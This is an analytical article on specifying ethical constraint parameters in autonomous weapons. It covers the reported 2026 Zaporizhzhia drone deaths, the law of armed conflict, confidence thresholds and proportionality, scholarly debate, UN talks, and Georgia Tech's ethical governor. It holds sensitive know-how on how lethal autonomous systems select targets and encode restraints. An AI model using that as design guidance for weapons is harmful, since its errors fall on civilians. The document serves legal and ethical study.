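# Specifying and calibrating ethical constraint parameters in autonomous weapon control systems

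## Autonomous weapons, the rules of war and the settings that stand for them

Ethical constraint parameters are values in a weapon's control software that limit its use of force. One may set how sure the system must be that an object is an enemy radar before it fires, and another may cap the civilian harm that a strike may risk. These settings matter most in autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Because nobody approves each strike, most of the restraint has to be in the software, or in the orders for the weapon's use, before anyone activates it.

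The settings stand in for the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, and for the orders that a state gives its own forces. A setting can therefore go wrong because somebody picks a bad value or because the value is a poor substitute for the rule behind it.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On August 24 The New York Times published an investigation in which Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that the drone had picked its own target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises their account that operators sent the drone toward a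 particular gas station and its software chose what to hit in the last stretch of the flight, reportedly a propane tank, a type of object its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone failed to get around a neighbouring building and blew up nearby without reaching a tank.

Some parts of this account are better established than others. The explosion and the deaths are established, although early reports counted two dead. So is the hardware in similar drones. Reporters photographed the computers inside two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars.

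The claim that the fatal drone chose its own target is an inference from evidence reported in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. An unencrypted module held images of the terrain and code that, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of target the system would attack. All of these findings come from the Ukrainian side, and the Times article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting.

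The missing antennas prove little on their own because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, a drone can fly a pre-programmed route without a link. The main evidence is the code. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type. Rzeczpospolita reports that she said this was true only if the findings hold up, a condition The Insider omits.

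If the account is right, the drone was constrained to some extent by a set destination and a list of objects to attack there. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a minimum confidence score or a limit on harm to bystanders. The list reportedly included an object commonly found at ordinary filling stations, so restricting the drone to listed targets would not by itself make an attack lawful.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

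The most widely cited definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation and guardian of the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that select and engage (apply force to) one or more targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when information from its sensors matches a generalised "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, defines a profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples. Because anything that matches the profile can trigger a strike, the user does not know beforehand exactly who or what the weapon will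 hit, or when and where.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do some loitering munitions, which circle an area until a target appears, and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

Several systems that people often call autonomous fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A remotely piloted drone does because its operator picks the target over a radio link, even if software keeps the aircraft steady. So does a drone that locks on to a target after its operator has chosen it. According to Meduza, Russia and Ukraine until recently used machine vision at scale only in this way. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones work similarly. Outlook India reports that the operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command to engage, and the software does most of the rest. Decision-support software is also excluded because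 it recommends targets to people and applies no force itself. Israel's military describes its data-processing tools this way and says that officers approve each target.

Drones on either side of this line could carry the same camera and cheap computer. They differ in who picks the individual target, which is why the code matters so much in the Zaporizhzhia case.

Other official definitions are similar to the ICRC's. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the United States Defense Department's 2023 directive and a June 2026 draft from the UN talks on such weapons. Both define the weapons as selecting and engaging targets without an operator's intervention. Sari adds that, as these systems are usually understood, an operator defines a category of targets and the machine looks for members of it, rather than defining its own set. People and machines therefore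 share the task of selection even in a fully autonomous weapon. The human share is the settings, which people choose in advance for cases they have not seen.

### The legal rules behind the settings

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also regards its core rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States.

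Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52). Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 41 protects combatants who have surrendered or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

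Some objects pass that test by their nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Others pass it only for a while, because of their location, use or intended purpose. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A target profile works much better for the first group. The shape of a warship is decent evidence that it is a warship, and a warship stays a military objective from one hour to the next, whereas the shape of a propane tank doesn't show who will use the gas.

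Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) extends the presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The ICRC reads the law as requiring the attacker to assess whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack. No article gives a percentage at which doubt ends, so a programmer who writes a confidence threshold into a weapon is supplying that figure.

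The proportionality rule, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. The harm includes any indirect effects that the attacker could reasonably foresee, however delayed or distant, so a foreseeable failure of a hospital's power supply counts as well as the damage from the blast. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether anyone can compute such a judgement.

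When a weapon can strike several times, the ICRC treats each occasion on which it selects and engages a target as a separate attack. In judging a strike, a commander may count the military advantage of a wider operation only if the strikes belong together, as when several munitions target the radars of one air-defence system. On this reading, a cap on civilian harm for a whole mission cannot replace a judgement about each strike.

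Article 57 sets out the precautions required in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (57(2)(a)(i)) and must choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm (57(2)(a)(ii)). They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive (57(2)(b)), and they must warn civilians where circumstances permit (57(2)(c)). Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack would endanger civilians least (57(3)). "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

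A technical safeguard does not fulfil these duties by itself. The ICRC makes this point about self-deactivation mechanisms and sensor-based fuses, and the same reasoning applies to software settings. If a commander could feasibly use a weapon that lets a person intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the commander to use it, however carefully tuned the autonomous weapon is.

The ICRC holds that the user must satisfy these rules at activation. Since no human decision follows, the user has to be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. Sari disagrees about verification. He argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object that the system selects, which nobody knows at activation, so the user cannot fully meet the duty then. The disagreement affects which settings matter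 most legally. If the ICRC is right, the limits on area, time and target type matter most, because they make the advance assessment manageable. If Sari is right, part of the verification happens during the flight, and the confidence that the machine must reach before it fires becomes part of how a state meets a legal duty.

Rules of engagement are orders from a state or commander on when force may be used. They are often stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what it forbids. A government might, for instance, order its forces not to attack enemy radars within 20 km of a neutral country's border, for diplomatic reasons unrelated to the radars' legal status. Such orders also change during a campaign, sometimes at short notice. Two settings can therefore have the same value even though one reflects a legal minimum and the other a commander's current preference. Anyone who wants to loosen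 a setting needs to know which it reflects.

### Four kinds of setting

The values that encode these rules fall into four groups. The examples are hypothetical.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Blocks an action whatever the expected gain | Never apply force to a building on the hospital list |
| Threshold | Permits force only if a measured or estimated quantity reaches, or does not exceed, a value | Hold fire unless the confidence score for "enemy radar" is at least 0.95 |
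| Weight | Fixes how much one consideration counts against another | In choosing when to strike, count expected civilian harm ten times as heavily as delay |
| Limit of area, time or target type | Confines where, for how long and against what the weapon operates | Engage only radars, inside one 5 km square, for at most 30 minutes |

Prohibitions, thresholds, weights, and limits of area and time fail in different ways. A prohibition holds regardless of military gain, but only for things the system recognises as covered, so it does not protect a hospital missing from the list. A threshold is only as reliable as the estimate that the software compares with it. A weight allows a large enough military gain to outweigh any given harm, which a prohibition exists to prevent. Limits of area and time are the easiest for the machine to apply because they depend on a position fix and a clock rather than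 on interpreting a camera image. An evaluator can check them fairly directly, though jamming can disturb the satellite signals that many drones use to determine their position.

Limits also have the longest legal history. A 1907 Hague convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions includes a numerical limit. A weapon can be exempt from the ban if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

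### Two meanings of calibration

Engineers use "calibration" to mean two things, and a reviewer who confuses them can approve a bad system. Calibrating a setting means adjusting its value until the system behaves as those responsible intend. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, if the system gives 1,000 objects a score of 0.9 each, it has identified about 900 of them correctly.

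A weapon can have calibrated scores without having the right threshold, and vice versa. Suppose the commander wants no more than one error in twenty for any object that the weapon may attack. If the scores are calibrated, the threshold should be 0.95. If it is set at 0.6 instead, four in ten of the objects that only just pass will be something other than what the label says, and somebody has to raise the threshold. But if the threshold is already 0.95 and only 70% of the objects that score 0.95 are what the label says, the scores need correcting.

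### What is known of weapons in service

Most of the restraint that outsiders can see in fielded systems comes from limits on their use and from human supervision. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars or warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and human operators watch almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines.

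Sari's 2026 paper gives much the same picture. His standard example is the Phalanx, an American gun system in service since 1980, which searches for, tracks and fires on incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. It is restrained largely by limits on what it shoots at and where. Policy advice has also favoured such limits. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a 2020 joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which said states should combine three kinds of control. One was control over a weapon's parameters of use, including the type of target.

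The publicly known examples of explicit ethical weights are in research prototypes, as are those of software that checks each proposed strike against coded rules, such as the ethical governor built at Georgia Tech. The ICRC's description of current practice does not mention either in a fielded weapon. This is weak evidence that fielded weapons lack them, because states rarely publish the values in their weapons' software, and a system could use a confidence threshold or a cost function for years without outsiders learning of it.

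According to the ICRC, armed forces are widening the range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons, and investing in swarms and in AI for targeting. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. As of late August, there were no reports of deaths from them. Limits on area and target type do much less to protect civilians in a city with gas stations and pedestrians than in the empty sea around a warship.

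## Deciding which judgements can be given a number

An autonomous weapon used over a city needs more than limits on where and when it can operate. Somebody also has to judge who is near the target, how badly a strike would harm them, and whether the target justifies that harm. People have to decide which of these judgements should be given a number before they choose the numbers.

A restraint can be a fixed rule that no commander may change, a value that a person sets before the mission, a quantity that the machine estimates during the mission, or a judgement left to a person. The choice depends mostly on whether the relevant facts can change after activation, whether a sensor can measure them, and whether people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the answer. Better sensors can help the machine track changing facts, but they can't settle a disagreement about values.

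### Military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit

To apply the proportionality rule by calculation, a program would have to express civilian harm and military advantage in the same unit, and no such unit exists. Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, accepts this. He writes that commanders can usually estimate how many people a strike will kill but can rarely say how many it will save. Military advantage is mostly ground gained or enemy forces weakened, and its value depends on the commander's plan. In his example, a single tank matters a great deal if it blocks the road chosen for a major offensive, but much less if the commander has chosen another road.

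The harm has no single unit either. The rule covers deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects and any combination of them. To combine these into one total, a program would need an exchange rate between, for example, a lost leg and a destroyed bakery, and the law does not provide one.

People still compare things that share no unit. Killing fifty civilians to destroy one empty truck is plainly excessive, while breaking a window to destroy a headquarters is not. Between such extremes, the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available before the attack. Two reasonable commanders may reach different answers and both act lawfully. A program can reproduce one commander's answer, but that doesn't establish that it was the right answer to reproduce.

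A number looks most natural when lives are at stake on both sides. Zając quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. He applies this to an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men and launched missiles at a building he knew held a mother and her child. Hurka's ratio allows the trade if the two men would otherwise have died, but would not have allowed it with two mothers and four children inside. But Hurka says that such comparisons can't be precise, and Zając adds that cases this clear are relatively rare in war.

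Software also needs a default for unclear cases, and scholars disagree about what it should be. Yoram Dinstein reads the law as treating an attack as "excessive" only when the disproportion is beyond doubt, so doubtful attacks may go ahead. Adil Haque argues that, ethically, an attacker should hold back unless the attack is clearly proportionate. A programmer has to choose one of these rules to apply to every doubtful case, and the choice could matter more than the accuracy of the estimates.

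### Do Zając's three parts separate?

Zając divides the proportionality test into an estimate of collateral damage, an assessment of military advantage, and a judgement of whether the damage would be excessive. He argues that different people can do these steps at different times. He thinks software could do the estimate at least as well as human analysts, because the task is "physics, not ethics". People would do the other two steps, sometimes hours or days before a strike.

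Military practice partly supports him. Staffs already use software for such estimates, and a commander who relies on it is in much the same position as one relying on an expert analyst. Zając uses the division to propose three ways of using autonomous weapons lawfully. Forces could confine them to places without civilians, commanders could judge the proportionality of a particular strike in advance, or they could attach a "price tag" of acceptable civilian harm to each type of enemy equipment, a kind of numerical casualty limit.

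The estimate is less purely physical than he suggests, though. It also depends on who will be in the street at four in the afternoon, which has to be judged from observation and assumptions about people's routines, and on who counts as a civilian. A man loading a truck belongs in the total if he is a shopkeeper but not if he is directly participating in hostilities, so any mistake about distinction carries over into the estimate.

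Indirect harm is even harder to quantify. Zając insists on counting it, and gives the example of a strike on a bridge that also damages a power plant, and people then die because they can't charge their phones to call an ambulance. He proposes that staffs load a database of such sites into the weapon, with restrictions on attacking anything at or near them. That might protect people well, but it replaces the estimate with a prohibition, so it doesn't show that software can forecast how many people a blackout will kill.

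Choosing how to express the estimate also involves a value judgement. An average of two deaths could mean two nearly certain deaths or a 2% chance of a hundred deaths. A commander might reasonably accept one and refuse the other, but can't tell from the average alone which they are approving.

The biggest problem is that a commander's judgement can become outdated before the weapon fires. Suppose that at 6 a.m. a commander decides that destroying a tank on the offensive's route would justify a certain risk to people nearby. At 9 a.m. headquarters moves the offensive to another road. At 10 a.m. the weapon finds the tank, correctly estimates that the risk is within the commander's limit, and fires. Neither the commander's judgement nor the software's estimate was wrong when it was made, but destroying the tank no longer justified that risk.

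So different people can do the three parts, as Zając says, but the early judgements are good only while the facts behind them hold. They are most likely to stay good in a war of attrition, where destroying a tank is useful mainly because the enemy then has one fewer. They are least likely to stay good for bridges and anything else whose value comes from its position.

### The case against encoding the judgement

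The British roboticist Noel Sharkey made a similar distinction a decade before Zając but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) separates an "easy" proportionality problem, choosing and aiming a weapon to harm the fewest bystanders, from a "hard" one, deciding whether to use force at all. Software might help with the easy problem, but Sharkey argued that there is no metric a robot could apply to the hard one. For instance, a commander has to consider whether destroying a target will set back the campaign by turning the local population against the army.

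The ICRC makes a similar argument about people's legal status. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft counts as direct participation in hostilities if he means to help the other side, but he keeps his protection from attack if he wants the weapons for himself. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such assessments to numerical values in a target profile.

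Some of this depends on technology, and software has improved a great deal since 2012. A better program might use more context to guess why the man is stealing the weapons. It still wouldn't have a metric for whether an attack is worth the harm, because a lack of computing power was never the obstacle to creating one.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro compares the decision to kill with a judicial one. Applying law to a person means weighing the evidence about that person and staying open to the possibility that the rule doesn't fit the case. He holds that justice requires a human being to do this. A court that sentenced people by formula might give the same sentences as judges, but every defendant would still have lost the chance of a hearing. Reducing a weapon's mistakes with better software would therefore not answer his objection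 to autonomous weapons.

Much ordinary warfare also fails Asaro's standard. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not consider the soldiers in it one by one. If his argument is sound, a good deal of lawful fighting is also wrong, unless there is some further reason to single out machines. For a defender of autonomous weapons, this is a better reply than saying that the commander deliberated when choosing the settings, because that deliberation was about a category of targets and Asaro's claim concerns the individual.

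In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that even enemies at war stand in a relationship to each other, so an attack must be something that one person could justify to another. Sparrow argues that letting a machine select the victim fails to respect the enemy's humanity, because nobody has decided that this person should die. He acknowledges that this argument depends heavily on seeing the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use to kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on social convention, as the proper treatment of a corpse does. He still thinks the argument justifies a ban, but he also says critics have underrated the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains. His objection has little force where the target is an incoming missile.

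Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, two scholars of the ethics of war, object to the settings themselves. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), they point out that some of the worst atrocities in history were systematic. Organisers sorted people into categories and set up procedures, and participants came to see the victims as items to process and themselves as not really responsible. They argue that autonomous weapons encourage both habits. This is their reply to supporters of these weapons, who often present calm, rule-governed killing as an improvement on the violence of frightened or vengeful soldiers. Their concern would apply to a cap on civilian deaths, because once staff have entered a number, deaths below it may stop feeling like anybody's decision.

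Their historical evidence doesn't establish how officers who use such settings will behave. The danger also isn't limited to autonomous weapons, since a human officer can approve a list of targets just as mechanically. But if they are right, even a well-chosen number can do damage by making the people who rely on it less careful.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who led the work on the ethical governor at Georgia Tech, argues that critics hold machines to the wrong standard, because a robot only has to follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. It doesn't seek revenge for a dead friend, and it may combine information from more sensors than a person could follow.

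His main evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

The survey is good evidence that the human record is poor, especially since people tend to under-report their own misconduct, but it provides no evidence about robots. Arkin offered a research prototype and reasons to expect that machines could do better, but no record of an autonomous weapon outperforming soldiers among civilians. Moreover, the survey concerns attitudes and mistreatment, whereas proportionality mistakes often come from officers who are neither angry nor afraid.

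A third option is for a person to use the same sensors and software from a safe distance. A remote operator has no need to shoot in self-defence, and the software can still block a strike that breaks a rule. Arkin's argument therefore supports putting restraints in software more strongly than it supports removing the person. It also doesn't address the objections of Asaro and Sparrow, which apply even to a weapon that makes fewer mistakes.

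Some governments make a version of this argument. In September 2026, Russia told a preparatory meeting for UN weapons talks that autonomous weapons have large advantages that can reduce harm, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) replies that promoters of new weapons often promise precision, while today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't separate the technology's effect from the choices of the people who used it.

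### The computability argument

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, tried to prove that some moral decisions are beyond any computer. They used a variant of the trolley problem in which an engineer with a criminal past has written the control software for a railway switch. A robot must keep her in custody if the code could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The robot has the complete source code, which behaves deterministically, so a right answer exists and no information is hidden.

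No program can find that answer for every possible piece of code. The proof rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. If a program H could always determine this, somebody could write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it runs on its own code. D would loop forever if H returned "yes" and stop if H returned "no". H's answer would therefore be wrong when D was given its own code, so H cannot exist.

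Englert and colleagues also show that no program can always determine whether some input will make another program run a particular instruction, such as one that misdirects a train. This is true even if the engineer promises that her code always finishes quickly.

The theorem is sound but has little bearing on the decisions of a weapon in flight. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the case is artificial and that a program may still decide many instances correctly, and they do not claim that a human guard would do better. A cautious program could release the engineer only when it can prove her code safe, but it would keep some innocent engineers in custody, which the paper's definition of moral behaviour forbids. The equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire when in doubt, which reduces military effectiveness but usually breaks no law.

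Proportionality is also a different kind of problem, because a weapon doesn't have to work out what an arbitrary program will do on every possible input. Two simpler cases in the same paper are closer to war. In one, a guard shoots a woman who was about to abandon her plan to divert a trolley. In the other, the guard doesn't know that the switch the woman is pulling has rusted and won't move. People and machines both fail in these cases because they lack information.

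The proof matters more for checking the weapon's own software. No tool can determine for every control program whether that program could carry out a forbidden action. Engineers can still write restricted programs they can verify, which is a reason to keep the code that enforces prohibitions small and simple.

### What states have and haven't agreed

The ICRC wants a treaty to settle part of the allocation. It asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the targets and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

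The ban on targeting people rests largely on how quickly their status can change and how ambiguous the signs of it are. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states take it as surrender and others as a request to talk.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover systems that keep learning after activation, and probably complex swarms, whose behaviour users can predict only in probabilities. Artillery shells also scatter, so probability alone can't be the objection. But gunners have measured how shells scatter, and perhaps nobody has measured how a swarm behaves in the conditions where a commander wants to use it.

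The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed much of a draft report by the convention's expert group, including a ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. But the draft had no ban on targeting people, and it no longer included a clause restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed adding both.

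The group adopted its report on September 4. Its chair told the preparatory meeting that the text includes a definition, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. He mentioned neither of the ICRC's additions in that summary. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

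States already disagree about what the agreed wording requires. Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Russia said states should decide the forms of control for themselves.

The definition is also open to dispute. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, required them to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari points out that the new wording could cover distant sensors and processors merely because they can contribute to an attack. If so, a program that runs on a server far from the drone and estimates civilian harm might need a legal review as part of the weapon.

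The convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the effort failed. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

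The experts now have a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. For now, each state must decide under existing law which judgements its weapons may handle as numbers.

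### Six restraints allocated

The allocation below is for a hypothetical loitering munition that searches for air-defence radars on the edge of a town. It follows the ICRC's position on targets and keeps as much of Zając's division as the problem of timing allows.

| Restraint | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not target people | Fixed rule | A person can gain protection within seconds, and surrender has no agreed signal for a sensor to detect |
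| Attack only military radars | Fixed rule | A military radar's status is fairly stable, while that of a truck or hotel depends on its current use |
| Stay within an area and a time limit | Value set by a person before the mission | The right limits depend on what the commander knows about the area and how long it will stay true |
| Establish that an object is a military radar | Quantity the machine estimates | The answer is a fact that testers can check, and nobody else is looking when the object appears |
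| Forecast harm to civilians nearby | Quantity the machine estimates | The answer depends on who is there at the moment of the strike |
| Decide whether that harm would be excessive | Judgement kept by a person | Harm and advantage share no unit, and the advantage depends on plans that may change |

Both machine estimates still depend on human decisions. People must set the minimum confidence for calling an object a radar and decide which harms the forecast includes. They must also decide what the weapon does when it can't see the street, and the safest default is to hold fire.

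The ICRC's proposed rule against targeting people with autonomous weapons reduces the danger to people, including those trying to surrender, but doesn't eliminate it. Radars often have crews, as tanks and warships do, and a crew may try to surrender to a weapon that detects only their equipment.

The excessiveness judgement causes the most trouble in practice, because the commander has to make it at activation, for the worst strike that the other five restraints would allow. The machine can cancel a strike if it forecasts a worse result than the commander expected, but it should never authorise one that the commander hasn't already judged acceptable. If the commander can't accept the worst case, they can shrink the area or shorten the time. If that isn't enough, they need a weapon that lets a person approve each strike, which would no longer be autonomous, or they should not launch.

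## Writing prohibitions and permissions as machine-readable rules

A fixed rule such as "attack only military radars" has no effect on a weapon until somebody turns it into a condition that software can check. The classic attempt is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin's team at Georgia Tech had running as a prototype by 2009. The team took rules from the law and mission orders, wrote each as a logical statement, and programmed the order in which the software checks them. It also automated the judgement of whether civilian harm would be excessive by reducing it to a small table.

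The US Army Research Office funded the project. Communications of the ACM reported that the grant was $300,000 over three years and that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) wrote that one aim was to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller to keep its behaviour consistent with the laws of war and rules of engagement. The team tested the governor only in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions.

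The ethical governor is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the software version as a "bolt-on" component between the robot's control system and the hardware that carries out its commands. The governor lets a proposed use of force through only if it belongs to the set of ethically permissible responses. Otherwise it substitutes an acceptable alternative or the null response, ∅, which means no force. In the demonstrations, the control system proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so all the restraint came from the governor.

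### What a coded rule contains

The governor stores each rule as a record called a constraint, which has seven fields: its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin (the laws of war or the rules of engagement), whether it is active, a short description, a full description, a classification used to sort constraints, and a logical form.

One published example protects cultural property. It is an active prohibition that comes from the laws of war, and its full description says that cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, must not come under attack. Its logical form is:

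TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The first term is true if the software has identified the target with enough confidence. The second is true if the target is close to a cultural landmark. If both are true, the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack.

People read the descriptions, but the software acts on the logical form. A lawyer could therefore approve a sentence while the weapon applies a different rule. In this example, the sentence forbids attacking a museum, but the formula forbids attacking anything near one, including a tank parked outside. The formula also has no exception for a museum that has become a military objective because troops store ammunition in it. Both differences make the weapon more cautious than the law requires, but a drafting mistake could just as easily make it less cautious. A legal reviewer needs to approve the formula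 itself, ideally with examples of what it blocks and allows.

The governor stores rules from the two sources separately. Its long-term memory holds the laws of war and other rules that apply on every mission, and two people must approve any change to them. Its short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. A commander can therefore redraw the area where the weapon may attack without changing the rule about hospitals. Anyone who wants to loosen a rule can check its origin field to see which kind it is.

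Prohibitions can come from either the law of war or the rules of engagement, but obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement. This fits the law, which limits attacks but doesn't require them.

### The order of the checks

The governor considers force only while an operator has authorised it, a military need exists and someone has accepted responsibility. It turns sensor data, maps and mission information into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone", meaning the area where the orders allow attacks. It then makes four checks:

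1. **Identification.** The software must be confident enough about what the target is.
2. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must be false for the proposed attack.
3. **Obligation.** At least one active obligation must require the attack.
4. **Proportionality.** The software must find a way to attack whose expected collateral damage is acceptable for a target of that importance.

Failing any check blocks the attack. In logical notation, the governor permits force, F, only if

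F = I ∧ ¬(c₁ ∨ … ∨ cₙ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₘ) ∧ P

Here, I means that the identification is good enough, each c is a prohibition, each o is an obligation, and P means that the attack passes the proportionality check. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Any true prohibition blocks an attack, and the third check passes if at least one obligation is true.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the planning software and the operator. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor is supposed to notify friendly forces to take the target prisoner instead.

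Checking prohibitions before obligations settles conflicts between them. If a system is ordered to attack every convoy and a convoy stops beside a protected site, the prohibition overrides the order. This kind of refusal had some support in a survey Arkin ran as part of the same project, where 59% of participants said an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his 20s or 30s from the United States or Western Europe, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere.

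Rules of engagement mostly specify when force *may* be used, but the governor has no constraint type for permission. Because of the third check, a commander who wants to allow attacks on convoys without requiring them has to enter an obligation, or the governor will block them all. The obligation can't start an attack on its own, because the governor only filters what the control system proposes. But an investigator who read the coded order after a bad strike could easily think the commander had required the attack rather than allowed it.

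Missing information also has opposite effects on obligations and prohibitions. If nobody enters an obligation, the weapon can't fire. But if a hospital is missing from the map and the sensors don't recognise it, the software has no reason to apply the hospital prohibition, and the attack can pass the second check. A reviewer should therefore spend more time looking for missing prohibitions than for missing obligations.

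An early outline of the checks went straight from optimising proportionality to "engage target", with no instruction for what to do if no proportionate attack existed. The prototype did block force in that case, and the version that Arkin and colleagues published later includes the missing branch. But a programmer who worked only from the early outline could have built a weapon that fired after failing the fourth check.

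### A proportionality table with no ceiling

For the fourth check, the prototype gives each target a military necessity level from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most important. It sorts expected collateral damage into four categories: none, low, medium and high. A table lists which combinations are permissible. The team called the table's values purely hypothetical.

At level 1, the table permits an attack only if the software expects no collateral damage. Level 2 also permits low damage. Levels 3 and 4 permit anything up to medium damage, and level 5 permits all four categories, including high.

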